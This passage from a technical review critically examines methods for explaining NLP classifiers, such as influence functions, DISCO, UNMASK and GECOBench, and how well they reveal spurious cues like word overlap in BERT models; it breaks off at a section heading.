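Removing the supporting examples had by far the largest effect, so the scores are informative. But part of the drop may occur because the predicted label becomes rarer in training. In the inference example that Han and colleagues print, all the supporting examples have that label. If this is typical, removing 1,000 of them would lower the model's confidence in the label anyway. Removing random examples doesn't control for this. The check also removes 1,000 examples at a time, while a developer would read only the top few.

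Influence functions are also slow. Scoring 10,000 examples for one test text took about ten minutes on a graphics card, even though Han and colleagues had frozen the first eight of BERT's twelve layers. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that most methods of this kind describe the average model expected from a dataset and often overlook how a specific model was trained. A developer needs to know about her own model, which may have learned a shortcut that another training run would not have.

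### Word overlap among influential examples

For the sentences about the manager and the secretary, the BERT model of Han and colleagues correctly predicted entailment. The training example that most supported this prediction was a pair whose premise and hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun." Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". None of the top examples was about managers, but all of them, including those that opposed the prediction, had heavy word overlap. A developer who read them could suspect that the model was relying on word overlap, which no highlight would have shown her.

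To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fit a curve to the training examples,

$$\text{overlap}_i \approx a + b\,I_i + c\,I_i^2$$

where they have rescaled the influence scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive $c$ means that overlap is higher among influential examples in either direction. They tested this on 30 examples from HANS, a dataset by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. The average $c$ was about 0.0033. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, this term adds 0.33 to the overlap of a training example whose influence is ten standard deviations from the mean. On 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, $c$ was only 0.00065.

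The value was practically the same whether or not BERT had predicted entailment. Han and colleagues infer that the model still detects the overlap when it predicts non-entailment. Another explanation is that influential examples tend to resemble the test text. Every HANS example has complete overlap, so resemblance alone would select pairs with high overlap, however the model uses it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it.

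One of their experiments is harder to explain by resemblance. They negated the hypothesis in HANS pairs where it had followed from the premise, for example by changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor". The premise and hypothesis still shared most of their words, but the average $c$ for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005. The average for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003, so examples with negation became more common among the influential ones. The influential examples evidently depend on more than the overlap in the test pair.

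Han and colleagues also compared influence with highlights by removing one word from the test text and counting how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same. On sentiment, as expected, removing the word that most supported the prediction changed more of these examples than removing a middling word. On inference, removing the word that had supposedly counted most against the prediction caused the largest change. Only 33 percent of the top examples remained, compared with 46 percent after removing the most supporting word and 79 percent after removing a middling one. They conclude that the two kinds of explanation can disagree on inference.

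But their highlights came from gradient times input, which appears to have given planted cues the wrong sign in many of Bastings and colleagues' tests with BERT. A word with a large negative score may therefore have supported the prediction, and the disagreement could come from a flaw in this one method. The argument that highlights can't represent word overlap doesn't depend on this comparison.

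### Highlighting words within training examples

A list of influential examples leaves the developer to work out what they have in common. This is hard if the examples are long reviews. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, propose training-feature attribution, which also highlights the words that made each training example influential. In one version, they compute the gradient of the influence score with respect to the words of the training example:

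$$\nabla_{x_i} I(x_{\text{test}}, x_i)$$

Highlighting words in influential training examples can reveal a word that doesn't occur in the test text. In an illustration of the method, a classifier wrongly labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and a highlight on "!" in the training example "shut up!" suggests that punctuation is the cue. For single-word cues, the method takes the top word from each of the most and least influential training examples and lists the words that appear most often. For patterns, it shows the developer the highlighted training examples.

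They first tested the method on 100 IMDB test reviews that each contained a typed score. An explanation succeeded if its top five words included a number from 1 to 10. On HANS, they tested pairs that BERT had wrongly labeled as entailment. An explanation succeeded there if the top word in the training pair occurred in both the premise and the hypothesis, which would suggest overlap. Some versions replaced influence with a criterion that needed less computation, the distance between the model's internal representations of the two texts. Others trained a small classifier to tell the most and least influential examples apart by their words.

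| Method | Typed score found | Shared word found |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on the test text, gradient | 64% | n/a |
| Highlights on the test text, integrated gradients | 78% | n/a |
| Influential examples without highlights | 0% | 32% |
| Influence with gradient | 98% | 38% |
| Influence with integrated gradients | 78% | 40% |
| Influence with word classifier | 48% | n/a |
| Similarity with gradient | 84% | 72% |
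| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% | 81% |
| Similarity with word classifier | 99% | n/a |
| Random | 2% | 17% |

The best combinations beat ordinary highlights on the typed scores, but others did worse. Integrated gradients with similarity did best on HANS but second worst of the combinations on IMDB, so a developer wouldn't know in advance which combination to choose. Similarity may have done well on HANS largely because it found training pairs with high overlap, in which almost any highlighted word would occur in both sentences. The published comparison doesn't include similar examples without highlights, so it doesn't show how much the highlights added.

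The IMDB test also counts only successes. Replacing each score with its opposite changed the prediction in 34 percent of the reviews, and removing the score changed it in 9 percent. So the classifier used the scores, but they did not decide the label in most reviews. A method that highlights a score in 98 or 99 percent of reviews may reflect what is common in influential training texts more than what decided each prediction. Its results still help someone looking for faults in the data, but they are weaker evidence about a single prediction.

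Ordinary highlights may also work better than Pezeshkpour and colleagues found when they planted a token in the data. Bastings and colleagues attribute those poor results to averaged gradients, so a better gradient setting might remove much of the advantage that training examples have over highlights for single-word cues. It would not help with relations between words, where the argument against highlights is strongest.

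Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found a previously unreported pattern of this kind. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most influential examples for "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" included a question about whether one kind of basil was the same as another. They suspected that BERT relied on the form of the question, so they changed "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" This should reverse every answer, but only 23 percent of the predictions changed. The result supports the suspicion that BERT handles such questions badly. However, the form of the question did not predict either answer in the training data, so it isn't a spurious cue in the usual sense.

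The procedure needs suitable test texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building them the biggest challenge, since each text must either contain the cue or be one where the cue misleads the model. Ordinary highlights have the same difficulty with unknown cues.

### A user study with nine graduate students

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people. They planted neutral adjectives, common first names, or male and female pronouns in IMDB reviews as cues that were unreliable in the test set. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each completed three tasks, and each task used a different explanation method and type of cue. The students saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could type in their own texts to see what the model predicted.

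| Explanation | Cues identified | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlights (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlights | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential examples alone were almost useless, and most students gave up on them early. This is the study's clearest result, and it counts against the hope that people will spot a pattern just by seeing the right examples. It is less certain that highlighted training examples work better than ordinary highlights. Each method had only nine trials, and the students queried the model more often when they had highlighted training examples, so some of the gain may have come from their own experiments.

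The students also knew to look for words associated with a label. All the planted cues were words, which suits ordinary highlights, so the study does not show whether highlighted training examples help people discover a relation such as word overlap.

### Extracting rules with DISCO

A developer who studies predictions one at a time must still recognize that several of them share a cause. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, instead search the whole training set for phrases that lead a model to one label. DISCO starts by collecting frequent word sequences and then measures how strongly each sequence $s$ goes with a predicted label $y$, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

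$$\text{NPMI}(s, y) = \frac{\log \frac{P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}}{-\log P(s, y)}$$

The score is 0 if the phrase and the prediction are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The probabilities come from the model's predictions on the training data, so the score reflects the model's behavior and not just the labels. But it measures only correlation. If a model classifies most reviews containing "because he's" as negative, other words in those reviews may be responsible.

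DISCO tests this by combining the phrase with other texts, chosen because the model gives each label a probability near one half. If the average probability of the label across the new texts is above 0.7, DISCO reports a rule such as "because he's" → negative. The test shows that the phrase can shift the model's prediction by itself. But the new texts are often ungrammatical. One of them begins "while because he 's laughing at the movie". The model may process such texts differently from ordinary reviews, a problem that also arises when researchers delete words.

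Zhang and colleagues tested how many known cues DISCO finds by planting phrases of three or four words at the start of training texts. For example, "the following comment is" was paired with negative film reviews. They varied the share of texts with a planted phrase (20 or 80 percent) and the share of those that had the expected label (60 or 90 percent). When both shares were high, DISCO found the phrases on three of four datasets, and it found all of them on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. It did less well on SST2. How consistently a phrase appeared with its label mattered more than how many texts contained it.

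The missed phrases are hard to interpret because a phrase that agrees with the label only 60 percent of the time is a weak cue, and the model may never have learned it. Bastings and colleagues rule this out with a test set in which only the cue predicts the label, but Zhang and colleagues left their test set unaltered. As evidence that the models learned the phrases, they report how well DISCO's rules agree with word highlights, an odd standard for a method meant to go beyond highlights. Their abstract also reports an 18.8 percent regression in performance, whereas their results section describes the effect on test performance as minimal.

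On unaltered data, DISCO extracted 154 rules for a set of film reviews and 17 for SST2. It does not separate spurious rules from sensible ones, so the output could also include a rule such as "the best movie" → positive. Zhang and colleagues asked four machine learning developers to identify the rules that were bad reasons for a prediction. The developers agreed completely on MultiRC, where some rules consisted of punctuation, but for one model on SST2 they agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The experiments covered only unbroken phrases. Phrase rules can describe patterns across thousands of texts, but not word overlap, because it involves no particular recurring phrase.

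### Proposing and editing patterns with UNMASK

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, can express word overlap because it represents each pattern as a short program. One such program returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. For MultiNLI, GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 patterns. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each program matched its description. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172 patterns.

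They then looked for correlations with the labels in 70 percent of the data and tried to replicate them in the rest. They measured each correlation by its odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of a label are three times as high for pairs with the pattern as for pairs without it. They required an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts and corrected for the number of patterns tested, because some of the 172 would otherwise appear significant by chance. They selected the ten best patterns by a score that combined how strong the correlation was, how common the pattern was and how reliably it predicted the label.

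To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o edited pairs to remove it without changing the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the edited pair without seeing the intended label. For the $n$ accepted pairs, the effect is the mean shift in the probability of the label $y$ associated with the pattern:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[ p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j) \Big]$$

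The shift is negative if removing the pattern lowers the probability the model assigns to the label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. They repeated the test on three training runs of each classifier and got the same result each time.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Mean shift (points) | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
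|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | Used | Used |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | 188 | Used | Used |
| High overlap relative to all words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | 141 | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | Used | Used |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | 152 | Used | Used |
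| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | Used | Used |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | 47 | Used | Not used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | Used | Not used |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | 75 | Used | Not used |
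| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | Not used | Not used |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. (The mean shifts are apparently BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.)

### Correlation in the data and use by the model

The table shows that a correlation in the data poorly predicts what a model does. The pattern with the strongest correlation, an odds ratio of 10, was the only one that neither model was counted as using. The three overlap patterns had the largest effects, though their odds ratios were only 3 to 3.5.

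However, the verdict on the strongest correlation is doubtful. Removing that pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words, which passed the test. The pattern failed because there were only 27 edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test this small had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, yet they take the result as a sign that the models don't use the pattern. It would be safer to call the question open. RoBERTa's three other null results are more convincing because the shifts were small.

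The positive verdicts depend on the edits preserving the label. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted inference edits and found that 45 did, on a strict count. The other five had drifted slightly, for example from "never" to "rarely". If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good classifier should lower the probability of contradiction, but the test wrongly counts this drop as reliance on the pattern. If one edit in ten did this and each lowered the probability by 50 points, these edits alone would contribute 5 points to the mean shift, which was measured at 7.9 for negation. Such errors can't easily explain the differences between BERT and RoBERTa, because both models received the same edits.

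Some edits err in the other direction. In one published example, the hypothesis says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited version says the temples "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The program accepts this edit because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words, but most readers would call it a negation. If a classifier treats "cannot" like "not", the edit understates how much the classifier relies on negation.

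The shift also doesn't show how far a model lets a cue override other evidence. The test found that both models use word overlap, but their accuracy differed widely on HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. When the hypothesis merely reused words from the premise, BERT was right 10 percent of the time and RoBERTa 81 percent. On the two kinds of pairs where the hypothesis repeats a continuous part of the premise, BERT was right 1 and 5 percent of the time and RoBERTa 30 and 41 percent. Overlap therefore misleads RoBERTa much less often than it misleads BERT, though RoBERTa still gets most pairs with a repeated part wrong. This difference matters more to a developer deciding whether to deploy a classifier than the finding that both models use overlap.

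When there is no model to test, it is easy to make the reverse mistake of treating a correlation in the data as a fact about a model. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more often the preferred ones, with an odds ratio of 3.6. They attribute this to noise from a particular topic in the data, but did not test whether any model has learned to favor such answers.

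### Why removing sentiment words had no effect

For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten patterns each for SST2 and IMDB, all lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent". They had enough texts to test five of the SST2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns. By their test, BERT used none of them, with average shifts of 0.3 percentage points for SST2 and 0.7 for IMDB. They offer this as evidence that the test works, because sentiment words go with the label for a legitimate reason. In an appendix they go further and describe the words as correlations that models "have learned to ignore".

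The second claim doesn't follow. The edits must preserve a review's sentiment, so a positive review that loses "superb" must still contain other evidence that it is positive. IMDB reviews average 231 words and usually contain plenty of such evidence. Suppose BERT's raw output for a review is 6, a probability of 99.8 percent, and "superb" contributes 2 of the 6. Removing the word lowers the output to 4 and the probability to 98.2 percent. This shift of 1.6 percentage points is about half of what the test requires, although the classifier relied on "superb" for a third of its output. Replacing the word with another favorable phrase would make the shift even smaller.

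Some of Ravuru and Srivastava's other results suggest that BERT does use these words. Before editing any texts, they check whether a classifier predicts the label associated with a pattern too often in texts that have the pattern but the opposite label. It did so for all eight IMDB patterns. They caution that something else in such texts may explain the excess. A negative review that contains "superb" probably has more praise than most negative reviews. They also erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the eight patterns. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92 to 72 percent, which would be surprising if the model ignored sentiment words, although the erasure probably removed much more than these words.

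The null result therefore means only that BERT doesn't depend on any one of these word lists when the rest of the review points the same way. BERT may still use them. The test also can't distinguish legitimate cues from spurious ones. For example, on toxic comments, words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of all ten patterns, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list these words as a spurious cue, but an insult is as legitimate a sign of toxicity as "superb" is of praise. The effect was probably larger than in reviews because a toxic comment without its insults contains little that BERT recognizes as toxic, whereas a positive review without "superb" still contains other praise.

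Adding the word to reviews that don't contain it would be a better test of whether BERT uses it. Measuring the change in the raw output would also be better, because an effect can't be hidden there by high confidence. The sentiment experiment also used only BERT and one training run.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed and often removes several patterns at once, so the shift is only an upper bound on each pattern's effect. They planted no cues, and chose BERT and RoBERTa partly because earlier research had established which MultiNLI patterns each model uses. They could compare their results with that research, but the comparison doesn't show how often the test would miss a cue, or report one that the classifier doesn't use, on a classifier nobody had studied.

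## Do results on planted cues hold for ordinary text?

Planted cues let experimenters count how often an explanation misses the right answer, but they differ from the cues in ordinary text. Bastings and colleagues used invented tokens that appear in about one training text in six and always determine the label there. Spurious cues in ordinary data, such as negation words in MultiNLI, are mostly familiar words that predict the label imperfectly.

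Bastings and colleagues advise developers to choose an explanation method based on how well it performs on planted cues, while *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* calls planted tokens an extreme case. Researchers can make planted cues more realistic, for instance by using actors' names that are rare and predict the label imperfectly. Still, the advice is sound only if the methods rank in roughly the same order on natural cues.

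That order could change because an imperfect cue competes with other evidence in the text. Ordinary words also appear many times in BERT's pretraining data and pick up many associations there, whereas an invented token is associated only with the label.

### Gendered words in Wikipedia sentences

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the known cues are ordinary words. They took sentences about people from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote male, female and non-binary versions of each, which the classifier has to tell apart. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle" and "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling". A second, harder dataset changes only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence, so "Aunt" appears in all three versions. Each dataset has 4,830 sentences, made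 from 1,610 originals. According to the preprint (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), four annotators did the labeling by hand because GPT-4 was inconsistent at identifying names and gendered words.

They count a word as part of the correct explanation if it is statistically associated with the label. The three versions of a sentence are otherwise the same, so only the altered words qualify. (Strictly, "touches" and "touch" also separate the non-binary version from the other two, so a method that highlights the verb deserves credit.) They rescale a method's scores to be non-negative and sum to 1. Then, much as Zhou and colleagues did, they measure the share that falls on the correct words, which they call mass accuracy.

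A method that gives 0.9 to one of two correct words and 0.1 to an incorrect word scores 0.9. Omitting the second correct word doesn't lower the score, because the classifier may need only one.

The trained classifiers used the altered words. A classifier that ignored them would give all three versions the same label and be right about one time in three. The trained BERT models were right at least 98.7 percent of the time on the first dataset and 90.2 percent on the second. But high accuracy doesn't show that they used only those words. A model might also count "kitchen" as weak evidence for a female subject, as long as "he" outweighs it. An explanation that marks "kitchen" would then be faithful but lose points.

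A classifier can even need a feature that has no association with the label. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $e is random noise, and the classifier receives two features, $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = e$. Alone, $x_2$ carries no information about $y$, but subtracting it from $x_1$ gives exactly $y$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. A faithful explanation has to include it, and *GECOBench* counts that as an error. In the harder dataset, a "her" that refers to someone other than the subject could be a suppressor, because the classifier has to discount it.

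Wilming and colleagues compared eight attribution methods. On BERT, integrated gradients did best, and LIME and Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) also did well. But none matched a reference procedure that computes how strongly each word covaries with the label in the data. This procedure doesn't use the classifier, so it would give the same explanation for one with random weights. That is acceptable for testing whether explanations reflect the data, as Wilming and colleagues do, but a developer checking her model for shortcuts needs to know what that model does.

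On the harder dataset, most methods scored below 0.25. A method can score this low even when it ranks the correct words first, because it may give them only a small share of the total. So these scores can't be compared with the precision that Bastings and colleagues report, and they don't show whether the gradient norm would still perform best on ordinary words.

### Why the scores depend on which layers are retrained

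The most useful finding on planted cues comes from Wilming and colleagues, who retrained different parts of BERT and obtained classifiers with nearly the same accuracy but different explanation scores. In every case, they trained a new final layer for classification.

| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | Accuracy, all gendered words altered | Accuracy, subject only | Explanation scores, all gendered words altered |
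|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-C | Unchanged | Unchanged | 98.7% | 90.2% | Lower |
| BERT-CE | Trained from scratch | Unchanged | 99.8% | 96.6% | Higher |
| BERT-CEf | Fine-tuned | Unchanged | 99.8% | 97.4% | Higher |
| BERT-CEfAf | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 99.7% | 98.8% | Lower |
| One-layer attention model | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% | Highest overall |

Wilming and colleagues attribute the differences to gender associations that BERT's embeddings acquired in pretraining. Retraining the embeddings on sentences balanced by gender would weaken the link between "kitchen" and women, and the classifier would then rely more on the altered words alone. If they are right, the explanations for BERT-C may score lower because the model uses these associations, not because the explanations are wrong. They acknowledge that a developer cannot tell which is the case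 from the attributions alone. She could replace "kitchen" with a neutral word and see whether the classifier's output changes.

The explanation doesn't fit all the results. BERT-CEfAf also has fine-tuned embeddings, yet it scored lower than BERT-CE and BERT-CEf, whose attention layers stayed unchanged. Perhaps training changes the embeddings less when it can change the attention layers too. The one-layer model has no associations from pretraining, but it is also far shallower than BERT, and either difference could account for its high scores. Gradient times input did almost as well as the reference procedure on that model. Ali and colleagues traced distortions to LayerNorm and attention, so one would expect this method to do better in a network with fewer layers, whatever its pretraining. Testing a full-sized BERT trained from scratch on these sentences would help separate the effects of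 pretraining and depth.

BERT-CE learned all its embeddings from the benchmark's sentences, just as a model learns what an invented token means only from the data that contain the planted cue. If explanations are more accurate when embeddings are learned this way, tests with invented tokens overstate how well the same methods would find ordinary words such as "movie" or "not".

However, the cues in *GECOBench* only partly resemble real ones. They are ordinary words, but they occur in every sentence, determine the label almost perfectly, and are legitimate evidence for it.

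### Sentences joined into mosaics

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) leave the wording of sentences unchanged in their benchmark, *TextFocus*. They join two or four sentences into one text, half from a target class and half from other classes, using only sentences that the classifier labels correctly when classified alone. They assume that evidence for the target class lies in the target sentences and evidence against it in the others.

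Let $A_i^+$ be the sum of the positive scores in sentence $i$ divided by its length, and $A_i^-$ the same for the sizes of the negative scores. If $C$ is the set of target sentences, the benchmark's score is the share of attribution that has the right sign for its sentence:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} A_i^{+} + \sum_{i \notin C} A_i^{-}}{\sum_{i} \left( A_i^{+} + A_i^{-} \right)}$$

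Chance is about 0.5. The tests covered six explanation methods on versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that classify film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) or sort tweets into six emotions.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient average | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
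| Gradient times input | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

These results partly agree with those on invented tokens, where averaged gradients and gradient times input also did badly on BERT. The score for integrated gradients adds new information, because Bastings and colleagues never tried the unknown-word token as a baseline for BERT. Mariotti and colleagues compared five special tokens and found that the unknown-word token gave the highest and least variable scores.

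But the benchmark can't test the gradient norm fairly. A norm is never negative, so if "superb" in a positive sentence and "awful" in a negative one both have a norm of 5, both count as evidence for the target class, which is correct for only one of them. Mariotti and colleagues list the L2 norm among the methods that behaved randomly, but that result was almost inevitable because the norm has no sign. Signs may also help explain why Gradient SHAP was near chance here but among the best methods in *GECOBench*, where the rescaled scores are all non-negative.

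Mosaics locate the evidence only to within a sentence. If a classifier calls "the movie was awful" negative because of "movie", an explanation that wrongly marks "awful" gets the same score as one that correctly marks "movie", because both words are in the right sentence. The benchmark can therefore rule out methods that mark the wrong sentences, but it can't show which of the remaining methods would reveal a shortcut. Its scores also have a ceiling below 1 on long reviews, since a positive review often contains some criticism.

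### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and adversarial sensitivity

Other scores need no known cue, so researchers can apply them to any classifier and any text. The two most common measure what happens to the prediction when words are missing. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for text $x$, and let $R$ be the words that a method ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)$$

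$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

If the probability is 0.95 for the whole review, 0.25 without the highlighted words and 0.93 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.02. Good explanations should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose a third score. They search for a small change to the text that flips the prediction, such as a synonym, a misspelling or a different name, and compare the explanations before and after. If $\tau$ is the rank correlation between the two explanations, adversarial sensitivity is

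$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

It is 0 if the words keep their order and 1 if the order reverses. Manna and Sett reason that a different prediction must have different reasons behind it, so a faithful explanation should change. These are their results for BERT on SST-2, with synonyms as the attack:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Adversarial sensitivity (higher is better) |
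|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

(The usual definition of integrated gradients already includes multiplication by the input, minus the baseline, so the third row is probably the closest to it.)

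The plain gradient comes fourth by the deletion scores and last by adversarial sensitivity, far behind gradient times input. Manna and Sett conclude that the gradient is not sensitive enough. A simpler explanation is that gradient times input gives signed scores, while the plain gradient is scored by its norm, which has no sign. A two-class model has $p_{\text{neg}} = 1 - p_{\text{pos}}$, so the gradients for the two classes differ only in sign. When an attack flips the prediction, the explanation switches to the other class and signed scores tend to change sign, which reverses the order of the words. If "great", "film" and "a" score 2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the positive class, they score −2, −0.3 and −0.1 for the negative class, and $d$ is 1 although the classifier treats each word as before. The gradient norms stay the same, so $d$ is 0.

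The published numbers fit this account. Two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average, so scores above 0.7 mean that the order partly reversed. On news articles, where there are more than two classes and the explanations are no longer exact opposites, every method except the gradient scored lower. Manna and Sett describe scores like the 0.53 for integrated gradients without the input factor as moderate, but an explainer that ranked words at random would do about as well. They present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If the result depends on signs, passing isn't necessary either, because an unsigned explanation can be faithful about which words matter and still fail.

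Whether a word counts for or against the prediction may also affect the deletion scores. The gradient norm ignores this difference, so it also gives high ranks to words that count against the prediction, and deleting those words raises the predicted class's probability. This hardly mattered on invented tokens, where the gradient norm did about as well as LIME on single tokens and better on pairs.

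Deletion scores also favor LIME and SHAP, because both the scores and these methods measure importance by removing words. Rawal and colleagues make this objection for tables of data, where such scores may simply favor certain methods. The consistency score in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) is an extreme example. It measures whether two models with different explanations also have different attention weights. Attention weights, used as an explanation, scored 0.9999 on every model and dataset, as one would expect from comparing them with themselves.

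### Text unlike anything in the training data

Deleting words also produces text unlike the training data (called out-of-distribution text), as Sippy and colleagues pointed out. If "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad", the change in the classifier's output partly reflects the damage to the sentence. This problem affects LIME and SHAP as well as the deletion scores, and it may be why LIME's precision on invented tokens depended on what replaced the missing words.

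One control would be deleting the same number of random words. If that lowered the probability by 0.20 on average, a comprehensiveness of 0.36 would be much less impressive. Manna and Sett's comparison doesn't include a random ranking. Even with one, the correction would be rough, because deleting a verb damages a sentence more than deleting an adjective does.

Rawal and colleagues go further and argue that the score of an explanation for a realistic input should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones. They measure how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's output across real data. This avoids broken inputs, but if two words always appear together, such as "cotton" and "candy", it would probably not show which one the classifier uses. Separating them requires a text with one word and not the other.

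*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing words instead. For each review, a language model writes 20 altered copies, keeping some words unchanged and replacing the others so that the sentence stays fluent. Half of the copies are meant to preserve the predicted label, and the other half to push the prediction toward a different one. The method then fits a linear formula, as in ordinary LIME.

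This makes the copies more natural, but the language model then affects which words are treated as important. The procedure favors masking certain words, such as those with strong sentiment, and its instructions forbid replacing them with synonyms when the label should flip. If the classifier relies on "movie", copies that mostly vary "terrible" may reveal little about that reliance. The result also depends on the language model. For the same classifier on SST-2, agreement with human judgments was 0.681 using Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.682 using Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 using GPT-4.1.

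### Agreement with human rationales

Those figures measure how well the method agrees with human rationales, which are the words that people mark as reasons for a label. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Chance is 0.5. Mersha and colleagues use a different measure of agreement, mean average precision, which is high when the words people marked come near the top of the ranking. Only comparisons within a row of this table are meaningful:

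| Study and data | Measure | LIME | SHAP | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mihaila and colleagues, SST-2 | ROC-AUC | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.665 (integrated gradients) |
| Mersha and colleagues, IMDB | Mean average precision | 0.698 | 0.435 | 0.066 (gradient times input) |
| Mersha and colleagues, tweets | Mean average precision | 0.469 | 0.573 | 0.097 (gradient times input) |

All three rows are for BERT-base. LIME ranks last in row 1, first in row 2 and second in row 3. The gradient methods explain part of this conflict, because gradient times input also does badly on BERT by most other measures. But the order of LIME and SHAP also changes between long reviews and short tweets within one study. The samples are small, with 50 texts in row 1 and 100 in each of the others, and the comparison in row 1 comes from researchers who were proposing a competitor to LIME.

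Mihaila and colleagues blame LIME's poor results on broken text, but that can't fully explain its scores on their other datasets. LIME scored 0.336 on hate speech and 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences, both far below the chance level of 0.5. If broken text only added noise, the scores would move toward chance. Instead, LIME systematically ranked the marked words below the others, which suggests a more specific problem, perhaps with the signs of its scores.

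A more basic objection is that agreement with human rationales measures whether an explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model. Mariotti and colleagues recall an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that correctly pointed to the snow would score very low against human markings of the animal.

The same thing would happen with a planted cue. For example, "a charming and onea fun zeroa movie" is labeled positive because "onea" comes before "zeroa", but people would mark "charming" and "fun". An explanation that gives equal high scores to the two invented tokens and zero to everything else is correct, but its ROC-AUC against those marks is only 0.3, because each marked word scores below both invented tokens and ties with "a", "and" and "movie". An explanation that ranks "charming" and "fun" highest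 would get a perfect 1, even though the label doesn't depend on those words.

Mihaila and colleagues evaluate only texts that the classifier labels correctly, so that the explanations concern what they call valid decision logic. But a classifier can label a text correctly for an invalid reason. For example, a classifier that uses only the typed score will correctly label most reviews that contain one.

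### Testing planted and natural cues in the same model

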